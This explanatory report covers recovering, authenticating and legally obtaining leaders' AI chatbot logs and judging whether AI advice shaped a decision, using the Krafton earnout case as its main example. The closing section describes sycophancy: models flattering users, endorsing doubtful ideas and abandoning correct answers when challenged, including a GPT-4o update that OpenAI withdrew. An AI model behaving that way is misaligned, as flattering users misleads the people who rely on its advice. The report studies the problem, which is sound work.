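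An aide who wants to leave nothing with a provider can run a model on their own computer. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three programs that run models this way on Windows and Linux, entering ten scripted prompts and shutting each machine down normally. With LM Studio, he recovered every prompt and answer, along with the times and the model's name. With Ollama, he recovered every prompt typed at the command line but no answers, and the history file did not include prompts sent from other software. With llama.cpp, he recovered prompts included in the command that started the program, but none typed during an interactive session.

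Murtuza's 100% figures are for chats still on the disk of clean, unencrypted test machines, so they are close to a best case. He also found that LM Studio keeps uploaded files in their own folder, along with text extracted from documents, sometimes even after the user has deleted the conversation. An investigator may therefore learn from these files which intelligence report an aide gave the model, but not what the model answered.

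A chat can be recovered from some phones even after the user deletes it. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics* (Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues) examined ten Android apps that run models on the phone. Deleting a conversation removed it from storage but left its text in working memory as tokens, the units in which a model processes text. The team recovered all the tokens within the context window, the stretch of conversation that the model can use at once, and an average of 32.6% of those beyond it. This method works only while the app is still running, so a restart would prevent recovery.

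The same team also loads the recovered conversation into a working copy of the model so that an investigator can question the model about the deleted chat. The team describes the replies as credible evidence, but an inquiry should treat them more cautiously, because they are new text from a model that can make things up, whereas the recovered tokens record what the user and the model wrote.

These studies do not support a general figure for how often deleted chats can be recovered, because the work on ChatGPT gives no rate and the work on local models concerns different software. *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*, a journal editorial by Scanlon (2026), calls for more research on the traces that AI apps leave and on how providers disclose records.

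### Employers' logs, network records and bills

Staff who use a chatbot through work may create a record they don't control. Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations, stores prompts and answers where the employer's administrators can search them and set how long to keep them. Administrators also set the retention period for ChatGPT workspaces, with a minimum of 90 days, according to OpenAI's entry in Slack's app directory.

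Attachments can disappear before the chat does. OpenAI says some files in its Enterprise workspaces expire after 48 hours unless another period applies. The log may then contain a model's assessment of a document but not the document itself, so the investigator has to look elsewhere for the version the aide uploaded.

Some logs exist only if the employer switched them on beforehand. According to Forensic Focus' *Digital Forensics Round-Up, August 26 2026* (2026), a guide to ChatGPT workspaces and OpenAI's developer platform sets out which logs these are and how quickly the data expires. The investigator should therefore ask for the logging settings and the dates of any changes to them. An empty audit log is weak evidence that no consultation took place if logging was off, and the log doesn't cover a private phone in any case.

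Network records can show that a device contacted a chatbot's servers, when it did, and roughly how much data passed. They normally don't reveal the question or the answer, because the connection is encrypted. Kankanamge and colleagues identified traffic between their computer and ChatGPT, but only while their recording program was running. A later investigator must rely on the office's own network records, and many organisations keep them for only weeks or months.

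Bills last longer, since organisations usually have to keep financial records for years. A receipt can reveal an AI account that nobody mentioned, and an invoice for using a model through other software may show how much it was used each day. Neither can prove that a particular consultation took place. They are most useful for identifying which provider to contact.

### Other people's accounts and devices

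If the leader may have used a visitor's phone to consult the AI system, the investigator should list everyone who was present, in person or on a call, and ask each of them about accounts, screenshots and forwarded messages. The records last as long as any other user's, but the account holder can delete them without the leader knowing.

Such a log records what the phone's owner asked, but not whether the leader dictated the question, saw the screen or heard only a spoken summary. It is even weaker evidence if the owner was not logged in, because xAI may then keep the content only anonymously and would have difficulty matching it to anyone.

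Sharing a chat creates another copy. Fortune (2025) reported that when a Grok user pressed "share", xAI created a public link to the conversation, and that search engines indexed many of these pages, seemingly without users' knowledge. The user can revoke the link, but a recipient may have saved the text. An investigator should search messages and emails for such links as well as for text from the chat.

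### Testing whether a log is genuine and complete

A screenshot is easy to fake, and a user can edit an exported file. LM Studio's conversation files are readable text, so anyone with access to the computer can rewrite them. The best test is to compare the leader's version with one the leader could not alter, such as the provider's copy or an employer's audit log. If no such copy is available, an investigator can watch the account holder log in and download the chat again. This rules out an edited file but not an earlier deletion.

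The investigator should check the times against independent records. LM Studio names each conversation file with its creation time in milliseconds, and Murtuza suggests comparing this with browser history, network logs and the computer's event log. The investigator should first convert all times to one time zone, because servers often record Coordinated Universal Time, and an uncorrected difference of a few hours can make advice that came after a decision appear to precede it.

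WhatsApp on the iPhone numbers the records in its message database, so a missing number suggests that a message was deleted, even if its text can't be recovered. Many chatbots give messages random identifiers, so a deletion leaves no gap in numbering. But each message may also include the identifier of the one before it, and an investigator can then look for deletions by checking that each of these identifiers matches a message in the file.

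Those links also help with edited and regenerated messages. When a user rewrites a prompt or asks for another answer, a chatbot may keep the earlier version as a side branch and display only the latest. An accurate printout of the screen may therefore omit the answer the leader read first. The investigator should ask for all versions of each message, and for archived chats, which users can easily overlook.

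The content of a conversation log may also reveal that a message is missing. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) points out that information from a deleted message can persist in later ones, because a chatbot generates each answer from earlier messages in the conversation. If an answer refers to "the second bridge" but no bridge appears earlier in the log, a message may be missing, although the detail could also have come from the chatbot's saved memory or an uploaded file, or the model could have invented it.

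Finally, the investigator computes a hash of every file on receipt. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single letter produces a different one. Kankanamge and colleagues used two methods, SHA-256 and MD5, at each stage of handling. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the investigator first hashed it, but not that the file was genuine or complete when it arrived.

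### An invented example: the missing branch

Suppose an AI system lets users delete one branch of a conversation and leaves deleted branches out of exports. A minister who uses this system orders a strike on a weapons depot and gives an inquiry her exported chat, which contains four messages. The inquiry then obtains the provider's copy, which contains six, each with a link to the message it follows.

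| Message | Follows | Time | Content | In the export? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 21:04 | The minister asks whether to strike the depot | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 21:05 | The model advises waiting for another reconnaissance flight | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 21:09 | The minister asks what to do if no flight is possible | No |
| 4 | 3 | 21:10 | The model recommends a strike at 04:00, when the guard changes | No |
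| 5 | 2 | 21:26 | The minister asks for a draft order for a strike at 04:00 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 21:27 | The model drafts the order | Yes |

From the export alone, the minister seems to have asked for advice, received a recommendation to wait and rejected it. The links between messages are all intact, because message 5 does follow message 2. The only oddities are a 21-minute gap and the time of the strike, which first appears in the minister's prompt. A phone call during the gap with a general who suggested 04:00 could explain both.

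The provider's copy shows that two messages follow message 2, and one of them begins the missing branch. It also shows that the model proposed 04:00 sixteen minutes before the minister used it, so the inquiry can no longer treat the AI advice as simply a recommendation to wait. The inquiry also needs the general's telephone records, because he may have suggested the same hour.

To check the rest, the investigator removes differences in formatting and compares hashes of the four shared messages one by one. Hashes of the complete files would differ anyway, because the files have different formats and one has more messages. The hashes of each shared message should match. If those for message 2 did not, someone might have altered its wording as well.

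The comparison is possible only because the inquiry acted quickly. If the minister deleted the branch on 1 March and the provider followed a 30-day deletion rule, messages 3 and 4 could be permanently erased by 31 March.

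## The law on obtaining AI records

An investigator who knows where a log is still needs a legal right to see it. The laws that require an office to keep records do not always cover the same documents as the laws that require someone to hand them over. For example, White House staff may have to keep a chat log that the public has no right to see until years later.

### What counts as a presidential record

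The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers documents in any form, including digital, that the president or the staff who advise him create or receive in activities that relate to or affect his official duties. Private papers with no bearing on those duties are personal records, which the president keeps.

Raskin and Garcia told Trump that prompts and outputs "plainly fall within" this definition, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Demand White House Preserve AI Chatbot Records*. They have a strong case if the president uses his own account to discuss official business with a chatbot. He creates the prompt and receives the answer, and the definition does not require the answer to have a human author.

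Grok's answer about Venezuela is a harder case because Musk no longer worked for the government at the time of the conversation in December 2025. If he typed the questions into his own phone, the chat is a presidential record only if Trump "created" it by dictating the questions or "received" it by reading or listening to the answer. A White House aide's note taken in the room would qualify more easily.

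The Act also requires staff who send official messages from private accounts to either copy an official account or forward the message to one within 20 days. But this rule applies to messages between individuals, so it probably does not cover a conversation with a chatbot. The general duty to preserve records still applies, even on personal devices, as Roll Call's *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports. An aide's chat on a private phone may therefore be a presidential record that never enters a White House system.

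While a president is in office, the Presidential Records Act helps an investigator mainly by making it unlawful to destroy the AI system's log. The public cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, and he can restrict some categories, including confidential advice between him and his advisers, for up to 12 years. Congress and the courts can obtain records from the National Archives sooner, but the Archives normally receives them only when the president's term ends.

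### Whether the Act still binds the White House

The executive branch customarily treats the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions as binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*, so the office's opinion of 1 April 2026 against the Act carries weight. The office's head, T. Elliot Gaiser, wrote that the Act was "untethered from any valid and identifiable legislative purpose", according to Good Morning America's *DOJ, rejecting decades-old law, says Trump can keep his presidential records* (2026). Days later, the White House counsel, David Warrington, issued guidance to replace the Act. Polantz and Sneed (2026), in *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies*, report that the guidance covered only email and text messages and did not mention the president's own records. It therefore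 would have given staff no instruction to keep chatbot logs.

The government added a practical argument in September, when its lawyers told the federal appeals court in Washington that the Act discourages candid advice and intrudes on executive power by requiring the White House to preserve so many records, according to Foretek's *DOJ Says Records Act Chills 'Candid' White House Advice* (2026).

Opponents rely chiefly on *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), in which the Supreme Court upheld an earlier law on Richard Nixon's papers and tapes. The American Historical Association's *AHA v. Trump As Filed Complaint* (2026) accuses the Office of Legal Counsel of simply deciding that the Supreme Court was wrong, without seriously trying to distinguish the two laws. Just Security's *The Presidential Records Act is Constitutional* also supports the Act by noting that presidents have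 traditionally complied with it without serious objection.

On 20 May, Judge John Bates found the Act likely constitutional. He held that Congress could pass it under its power over federal property and its power to make "necessary and proper" laws, and that the burden on the president was minimal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Historical Association v. Trump*, his order requires the Executive Office of the President and the named officials to follow the Act's rules on preservation and disposal, but does not bind the president or the vice president.

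The government appealed on 2 June. Bates then paused the rest of the case, partly to spare the government intrusive discovery, but left the order in force. At the hearing on 16 October, the appeal judges searched for a limit to the president's claimed authority over his work documents, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* (2026). As of mid-November, the district court's docket showed no ruling on the appeal.

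For now, an aide who deletes an official chat could be in contempt of court, but the president could delete his own without breaching the order. A government lawyer told Bates that the president has "enormous discretion" over his own record-keeping. The Daily Beast's *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*, citing Politico, reports that the White House responded to Raskin and Garcia by saying it preserves "all required records". This response leaves open whether the White House regards the president's chats as required records.

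### Federal agencies

Departments such as Defense and State come under a different law, the Federal Records Act of 1950. House Oversight Democrats (2026) describe its purpose as making agencies create, preserve and manage records of their work and decisions. According to FedScoop's summary, the National Archives' guidance applies when agencies rely on AI results to make decisions, use them to conduct official business or incorporate them into an agency system.

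"Official business" covers most serious uses, though each agency sets its own limits. An analyst can reasonably discard an exchange in which a chatbot shortened an email, but not one in which it identified a ship's cargo and the analyst put the answer in an intelligence report. An investigator should ask for the agency's written policy as well as the log, to check whether a missing record broke the agency's own rules.

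Anyone can ask an agency for its records under the US Freedom of Information Act. The law doesn't cover the president and his closest staff, but an agency may still have copies of documents it sent them. The agency can withhold classified material and internal documents protected by a legal privilege, and it can be slow to respond. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* reports that the Freedom of the Press Foundation asked the Justice Department for its legal analysis of Trump's acceptance of a jet from Qatar. The department first estimated that the request would take 620 days to process. After the foundation sued, the department refused to release any of the memo. An agency could likewise refuse to release a chatbot's draft or summary that it had sent to the White House.

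### Freedom of information in Britain

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 can cover a minister's own AI chats. In March 2025, New Scientist used it to obtain ChatGPT logs of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "antimatter" meant. His department had refused an earlier request for his complete history because it mixed official and personal use, but it released the logs when the magazine asked only for chats in his official capacity.

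The release included both a minister's questions to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. This is unusually good evidence that he consulted it, but the release did not show what he did with the answers.

Wider requests have failed. On 1 April 2025, someone asked the same department for any minister's interactions with any chatbot, along with related policies, emails and briefings. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied in its *Response* (2025) that just finding out whether it held the information would exceed the legal cost limit of £600, or 24 hours of work. It suggested naming the chatbot, the minister and a range of dates. New Scientist's earlier, successful request had named one minister and one product.

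A department can also refuse a request as vexatious, even a sincere one, if it would impose a burden out of proportion to its value. The department hinted at this when it warned that even a narrower request might be an "unreasonable burden". A requester who can connect the chats to a particular decision has a better answer to that objection than one who is only curious about a minister's habits.

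The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, said in 2026 guidance that both prompts and outputs are covered. The Act also covers official information held in private accounts. But an authority can withhold information to protect policy-making, defence or national security, usually after weighing the public interest. Requesting the log early also helps to protect it, because it is an offence for officials to destroy requested information to prevent its release.

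When an authority replies that it holds no records, the investigator should find out how it knows. A requester asked the Scottish Government for interactions between special advisers (ministers' political appointees) and any large language model during the first half of 2025. The government replied in *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation* (2025) that it had no such records because the advisers "have confirmed they do not use AI for Government business". The reply mentions no search of accounts or devices, so it relies on the word of the people whose conduct was in question and on what they understood by "Government business".

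A statutory public inquiry has much stronger powers. In 2023, the Cabinet Office went to court to avoid giving the UK's Covid-19 inquiry the unredacted WhatsApp messages and notebooks of former prime minister Boris Johnson, arguing that some of the content was irrelevant. The High Court ruled that the inquiry's chair could demand the material and judge its relevance herself. The same power would apply to a minister's chatbot log. However, the government decides whether to set up such an inquiry.

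### Discovery and legal privilege

In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents that the other holds or controls, as long as the demand is proportionate to the case. This process is called discovery in the United States. It covers chat logs in the same way as emails, and a user who can download a chat history can hardly refuse to produce it on the ground that it is stored on OpenAI's servers.

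The lawsuit against Krafton shows how much AI records can reveal. The company had bought a games studio and risked owing its sellers up to $250 million more, and its chief executive asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying. The Delaware Court of Chancery quoted the exchanges at length in its decision. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that the exchanges were not privileged because the advice did not come through a lawyer. The chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted chat logs, and a court can draw conclusions against a party that does this. According to Romanek's *Yes, Your CEO’s AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*, the case does not seem to set a new legal standard.

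A criminal case in New York, *United States v. Heppner*, dealt with privilege more directly in February 2026. Bradley Heppner, a financier charged with fraud, had used Claude to work on his defence while he knew he was under investigation, and had then shared the results with his lawyers. The FBI seized copies in a search. Judge Jed Rakoff held that the documents were not covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose chats to others. He also held that giving the documents to his lawyers later did not make them privileged.

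Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected that claim because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, but left open whether the result would be different if they had.

In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan took a more protective view in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. He refused to make the plaintiff, who was representing herself, hand over her ChatGPT material. He treated it as work product and held that she had not given up the protection by using ChatGPT, because that was not the same as disclosing it to an opponent. The two decisions are partly compatible, because a person without a lawyer must prepare her own case. But they differ on how much it matters that the user typed the material into a commercial product, and neither binds other courts.

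These protections should seldom apply, because most leaders who ask a chatbot about a strike, an arrest or a dismissal are not preparing for a lawsuit. But cautious leaders may start to send such questions through their lawyers and claim privilege for the answers. The investigator should then find out when the lawyer became involved and whether the question concerned the law or the decision itself.

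The log can be harder to get from the provider than from the account holder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars many communications companies from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, even in response to a subpoena (a legal order to produce evidence). How far it applies to chatbot companies is unsettled. Prosecutors can ask a judge for a search warrant, but a private litigant will usually do better to demand the log from the account holder.

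Courts can also order the White House to produce records in a lawsuit. In November 2026, a federal judge in Washington ordered it to produce communications and records about Trump's executive orders against law firms, as Knezevich (2026) reports in *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*. However, a plaintiff needs a valid legal claim to get such an order, and wanting to know how a president made a decision is not enough.

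### What a legislature can demand

In the US House of Representatives, the majority party controls the committees and their subpoenas. In October 2026, Raskin and Garcia sent a letter asking the White House for a briefing on the president's chatbot use. They belonged to the minority, so the White House had no legal duty to reply. The letter could still put the White House on notice that the records mattered, which would make a later deletion harder to explain.

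The Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. They will take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. On 18 November, Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, released letters telling 13 of Trump's allies and relatives to preserve documents. According to Texas Public Radio's *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (2026), the letters concern the Trump family's business dealings, corporate corruption, misconduct at the Department of Homeland Security and the government's handling of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. AI advice is not among these subjects, so an aide who received one of the letters could not be sure whether it covered chatbot logs.

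Preservation letters do not compel anyone to hand over records, according to Head Topics' *House Democrat targets Trump family and top officials*. The White House had tried to discourage the investigations in advance. On 9 November, its new counsel, Will Scharf, warned Garcia that they "may cross the line into blatant criminality". Legal experts broadly rejected that claim.

From January, the committee will be able to subpoena officials and companies such as xAI. A subpoena to a company doesn't require files from the White House, but the president may still object to it. In 2020, the Supreme Court considered House subpoenas to Trump's accountants and banks in *Trump v. Mazars*. It held that courts must ask whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the demand is broader than necessary, how well Congress has shown its legislative purpose, and how much the demand would burden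 the president. A subpoena for every chat in Trump's account would be vulnerable under this test. A request for December 2025 conversations about Venezuela, in support of a bill on AI in military decisions, would be easier to defend.

House subpoenas are hard to enforce. If an official defies one, the House can refer him for prosecution, but the Justice Department, which the president controls, decides whether to prosecute. The House can sue instead, but lawsuits are slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021, behind closed doors and after a settlement. Most AI providers would have erased a deleted chat long before then.

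### Executive privilege and classification

A president can resist disclosure through most of these routes by claiming executive privilege. Its strongest form, the presidential communications privilege, protects confidential advice to the president. A weaker form, the deliberative process privilege, protects officials' discussions before a decision. Which privilege applies can decide a case. In a lawsuit over the government's legal memo on strikes against boats, a judge rejected the deliberative process claim in autumn 2026 but was still considering the presidential communications claim in November, CBS News reported.

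Neither privilege is absolute. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to surrender his White House tapes because prosecutors had shown a specific need for them in a criminal trial. An investigator is therefore more likely to succeed by requesting one conversation and explaining why no other evidence would do than by requesting everything.

It is less clear how the privilege applies to a chatbot. Courts protect advice to the president because advisers might hold back if they expected it to be published. A language model has no career or reputation to protect, so the claim is weaker for its outputs. The claim is stronger for the prompts, because they can reveal the president's thinking and the options he was considering, and he might ask less freely if he expected others to read them. A court could try to treat the two separately, but outputs often repeat much of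 the prompt. The claim is also weaker if the conversation took place on a visitor's phone, because the president had already shared it with someone outside the government.

Classification is a separate obstacle. A decision-support system that handles intelligence will normally run on a secret network, so its logs will be secret too. An agency can then refuse a freedom of information request for the logs, and in a lawsuit the government can claim that disclosing them would endanger national security. Members of Congress can receive classified material, which is one reason to request a closed-door briefing. They may not be able to publish what they learn.

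When someone types secret plans into a commercial chatbot, a private company may then hold text that the government refuses to show a court. An investigator who cannot get the text should ask for the times of the exchanges, the account and the model version, which are often less sensitive. These records could prove that the leader consulted an AI system before deciding, but not that its advice influenced the decision.

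| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Usual ground of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential Records Act | The National Archives, then Congress, the courts and eventually the public | Official prompts and outputs of the president and White House staff | The Act is unconstitutional, the chat was personal, or the restriction period has not ended |
| US Freedom of Information Act | Anyone | Agencies' logs and documents | Classification or privilege, often after a long delay |
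| UK Freedom of Information Act | Anyone | Official prompts and outputs, including those in private accounts | Cost, vexatiousness, policy-making, national security, or "not held" |
| UK statutory inquiry | The inquiry's chair | Any document the chair considers relevant | Irrelevance or national security |
| Civil discovery | A party to a lawsuit | Relevant logs that the other side holds or controls | Legal privilege, work product or disproportionate burden |
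| Search warrant | Criminal investigators, with a judge's approval | Devices, accounts and the provider's copy | Legal privilege |
| Letter from a legislative minority | Any member | Whatever the recipient chooses to provide | None needed |
| Committee subpoena | The majority | Documents and testimony from officials and companies | Executive privilege, excessive breadth or lack of a legislative purpose |

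## Reading the log and comparing it with what was done

To judge whether an AI system's answer influenced a decision, an investigator has to compare the log with what the leader wanted beforehand and what the leader's organisation did afterwards. The fullest public example is the lawsuit against Krafton, a South Korean games company. Its chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT in June 2025 how to avoid a payment of up to $250 million. After a trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery, Vice Chancellor Lori Will found that Krafton "followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations" (*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, 2026).

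That finding describes a match between ChatGPT's advice and Krafton's conduct, but it does not establish whether Krafton got the ideas from ChatGPT, because Kim and his colleagues may already have started on some of them.

### What Kim wanted before he asked

Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio that made the game Subnautica, in October 2021. It paid $500 million at once and promised an earnout, a further payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale. If the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters passed $69.8 million, Krafton would owe $3.12 for every dollar above that, up to $250 million. Revenue of about $150 million would trigger the full payment. Only revenue up to the end of 2025 counted, or up to June 2026 if the sellers chose to extend the period, so a late release of Subnautica 2 could save Krafton a lot of money. But under the contract,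 the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its chief executive, Ted Gill, decided the release date. Krafton could dismiss them only for causes such as fraud or a felony.

In May 2025, Krafton's finance staff forecast that an August release would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million in their base case and $242.2 million in their best case. Kim, who had led the purchase, felt Krafton had overpaid and feared he would look like a "pushover". On 20 May, he asked Cleveland whether there was "a need to rush the release". By the end of the month, he had brought in Krafton's legal department and Maria Park, its head of corporate development.

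Before Kim turned to ChatGPT, Park warned him twice. She told him that the new game was not in such bad shape, so Krafton would struggle to use its quality as an argument in a lawsuit. On 2 June, she added that dismissing the three executives, even with cause, would probably leave the earnout in place and expose Krafton to a lawsuit and damage to its reputation.

So Kim already wanted to avoid the payment, had raised the idea of delay and was considering dismissals before the first ChatGPT consultation that the court describes. These ideas could have come from ChatGPT only if he had used it earlier, which is possible. He wrote to Park that ChatGPT "starts to answer" that the earnout was difficult to cancel, which may mean that earlier replies were more hopeful. The phrase may also be an accident of translation, since the court received English versions of some of the executives' messages.

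Press accounts can distort this order of events. Fortune (2026) wrote that Kim "didn't call his lawyers" and opened ChatGPT instead, although the legal department was already involved. An investigator who relied on that account would wrongly conclude that the chatbot replaced human advice, when Kim had received human advice and disliked it. The sellers' claims also need checking. Video Games Chronicle's *Fired Subnautica 2 leads allege that Krafton CEO asked ChatGPT* reports that their pre-trial brief alleged Kim feared for his position as chief executive. Will found that he feared for his reputation, a weaker motive.

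### What ChatGPT proposed

The logs that Kim admitted deleting included the chat in which ChatGPT told him the earnout would be difficult to cancel. The court knew of that answer only because he had complained about it to Park on Slack. Will noted the deletion in a footnote but did not say she drew any conclusion from it.

Another output survived because Kim sent it to Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. It was a plan for what to do if the sellers refused to renegotiate, and its summary had five headings:

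- **Framing.** Krafton should stress the quality of the game and the trust of its fans, and counter the impression of a large corporation fighting a small studio.
- **Control.** It should lock down the right to publish the game on consoles and on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, as well as access to the code. It should also freeze the earnout on terms that left room for negotiation.
- **Legal defence.** It should write memos on the contract, log all communications and consult outsiders.
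- **Staff.** It should pay key people to stay and prepare to replace those who left.
- **Pressure and incentives.** It should combine legal and financial pressure with softer offers, so that moderates in the studio would push for a compromise.

Will also found that Kim set up an internal task force, Project X, at ChatGPT's suggestion. The task force was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. Her opinion quotes no output containing this suggestion, and her wording leaves open whether ChatGPT proposed the two aims or only the task force. The law firm Baker Botts's summary attributes the aims to ChatGPT as well. The difference matters because Krafton eventually carried out a takeover. An investigator with access to the exhibits should check who first used the word "takeover".

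### Dating each step

For each consultation, the investigator records when the user sent the prompt, when the output appeared, when anyone forwarded it and when the organisation first acted on it. The date of the first draft of any letter or announcement matters too, since people usually start preparing one days before they send it.

The most important date in the Krafton case is that of ChatGPT's five-point plan, which Will does not give. She describes the plan just after a message that Gill sent to Kim on 5 June, and the two documents are two pages apart in the same exhibit, so the plan probably dates from early June. But Yoon circulated a draft announcement for the studio's fans on 4 June, and the legal department circulated a draft letter to the founders on 6 June. Both drafts could have followed from a plan produced on 3 June, but not from one produced on 7 June. The chat's timestamp,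 or the time of Kim's message to Yoon, would narrow this down.

Shared wording can also help to date an output. One footnote describes messages between Krafton executives as being about "systematic materials for legal defense", a phrase from ChatGPT's plan. The exhibit includes messages from 8 June. If the executives themselves used the phrase, the plan probably existed by then, but if Will used it to label their messages, it doesn't help to date the plan.

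### Marking each recommendation

The next step is to list the recommendations and mark each one as done, not done or already under way. The investigator should split up any recommendation that contains several actions, because an organisation may carry out one and ignore the rest. In the table, "not shown" means the court's account describes no such action, which doesn't prove that Krafton never took it.

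| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force | Kim formed Project X | Done |
| Present the dispute to fans as a matter of quality and trust | It posted a message on the studio's websites on 12 June, after Yoon had circulated a draft on 4 June | Done, possibly already under way |
| Lock down publishing rights | It took over the studio's Steam access by late June | Done |
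| Lock down access to the code | It seized "other systems", which the court does not name | Unclear |
| Freeze the earnout, with conditions for lifting the freeze | The court describes no such freeze | Not shown |
| Prepare legal material | It sent the founders a letter on 10 June, after circulating a draft on 6 June, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work | Partly done, possibly already under way |
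| Consult outsiders on the legal defence | The court describes no such consultation | Not shown |
| Pay key staff to stay and prepare replacements | The court describes no such programme | Not shown |
| Combine pressure with incentives | It locked the studio out of Steam, then discussed settling the earnout for some amount | Partly done |

Will matched Krafton's conduct to three of the plan's five headings, so "most" is a fair summary. The match is looser when the headings are split into separate actions, and the details sometimes differ even within a heading. For example, ChatGPT had called for memos interpreting the contract, but the letter to the founders demanded that they return to their old roles and lead the game's development.

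The dismissals are not in the table because they are not in the summary Will quotes. Krafton fired Cleveland, McGuire and Gill on 1 July, which was central to its breach of contract. Park's warning of 2 June shows that Kim was considering dismissals before ChatGPT told him the earnout would be hard to cancel. On 27 June, Yoon wrote to Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." By then the negotiations had stalled, which is enough to explain the timing without further advice from ChatGPT.

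After checking what happened to each recommendation, the investigator should also take each important action and look for it in the log. Checking only the recommendations shows how much of the advice the organisation followed, but not how much of what it did came from the advice.

### Giving weight to distinctive details

Some matches are stronger evidence than others. Almost any adviser would tell a company in a contract dispute to prepare its legal case and to mix pressure with offers. Krafton would probably have done both without ChatGPT, so these matches are very weak evidence that it got the ideas there. Locking the studio out of Steam is more specific, but a company that wanted to stop a release would soon think of it anyway, because Steam is where most PC players would buy the game.

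A detail that is unlikely to have come from anywhere but the AI output is much stronger evidence. Errors are especially useful because two people seldom make the same odd mistake independently. In the court's version of ChatGPT's plan, the five headings are lettered a, b, a, b, c. If a Krafton memo had listed the same five points with the same faulty lettering, its author would almost certainly have copied them. A memo with the points in a sensible order would be much weaker evidence.

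The shared phrase about "systematic materials" is the closest the opinion comes to a distinctive detail. An investigator should compare such phrases in the original language, because a translator can turn two different Korean expressions into the same English one. The investigator should also check whether the phrase first appeared in Kim's prompt, because ChatGPT would then only have repeated it.

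Kim wrote that the goal of Krafton's message to fans was to win public support and legal validation, and he suggested having ChatGPT draft it. If ChatGPT did write the message, it influenced the wording but not the purpose, which Kim stated in his own words.

Based on the evidence in the opinion, Kim certainly consulted ChatGPT and considered its advice, since he complained about one answer and forwarded another. The advice very likely contributed to the creation of Project X and likely contributed to how Krafton pressured the studio. In May, Kim already wanted to avoid the earnout, so the advice did not give him that aim. The evidence that it contributed to the dismissals is weak. I would be more confident if the chats had survived, but they might also have shown that ChatGPT discussed dismissals at length.

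No higher court reviewed the account of ChatGPT's role. Krafton said it disagreed with the ruling and was evaluating its options, according to NDTV's *Gaming CEO Uses ChatGPT To Dodge $250 Million Payout. This Happens Next*, but there were no reports of an appeal. The Korea Times reported in *Krafton, Unknown Worlds settle legal dispute over bonuses* (2026) that the two sides settled on 30 June 2026 and agreed to withdraw all their lawsuits. Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all of the studio's staff, and Gill, whom the court had reinstated, left again, according to Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again*. The settlement also ended the planned second phase of the case, in which the court would have examined whether Krafton had acted with the primary purpose of depriving the sellers of the earnout, and might have looked more closely at Kim's chats.

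### What the prompts show about intention

The opinion quotes ChatGPT's outputs but none of Kim's prompts. This is a serious gap because a prompt can show how close a leader was to a decision before seeing any advice. A minister who asks whether to strike a depot may still be undecided. If she asks how to strike it, she has probably already decided to, and if she asks for a statement defending the strike, she almost certainly has.

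The most useful thing in a log is often the point where the leader's prompts change from asking "whether" to asking "how". If the change comes between two prompts, the output between them may have helped cause it, and the investigator should look for anything else that happened in that interval, such as a telephone call. If the first prompt already asks "how", the advice is more likely to have affected the method than the choice. Kim's request for a plan in case of "no deal" is an example, because Kim took for granted that Krafton would try to change what it owed.

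People sometimes ask "how" questions to explore an option they have not chosen. The investigator should therefore read the whole conversation and check whether the user also asked for the opposing case, and what information the user left out. If Kim did not tell ChatGPT about Park's warnings, its plan could not take them into account and would have been easier for him to accept than her advice.

### Sycophancy

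Language models tend to agree with their users even when the users are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training models on people's ratings of their answers, because people often prefer answers that support their own views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of releasing it because the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Kim's first known consultation came about five weeks later, though the opinion does not identify the model he used.

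Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues measured one form of sycophancy in *SycEval* (2025). They asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then challenged the answers. The models yielded to the challenge in 58% of cases, often changing to a correct answer, but in about 15% of all cases changing to a wrong one. An investigator who finds that a model changed its advice should therefore check whether the user supplied new information or merely objected.

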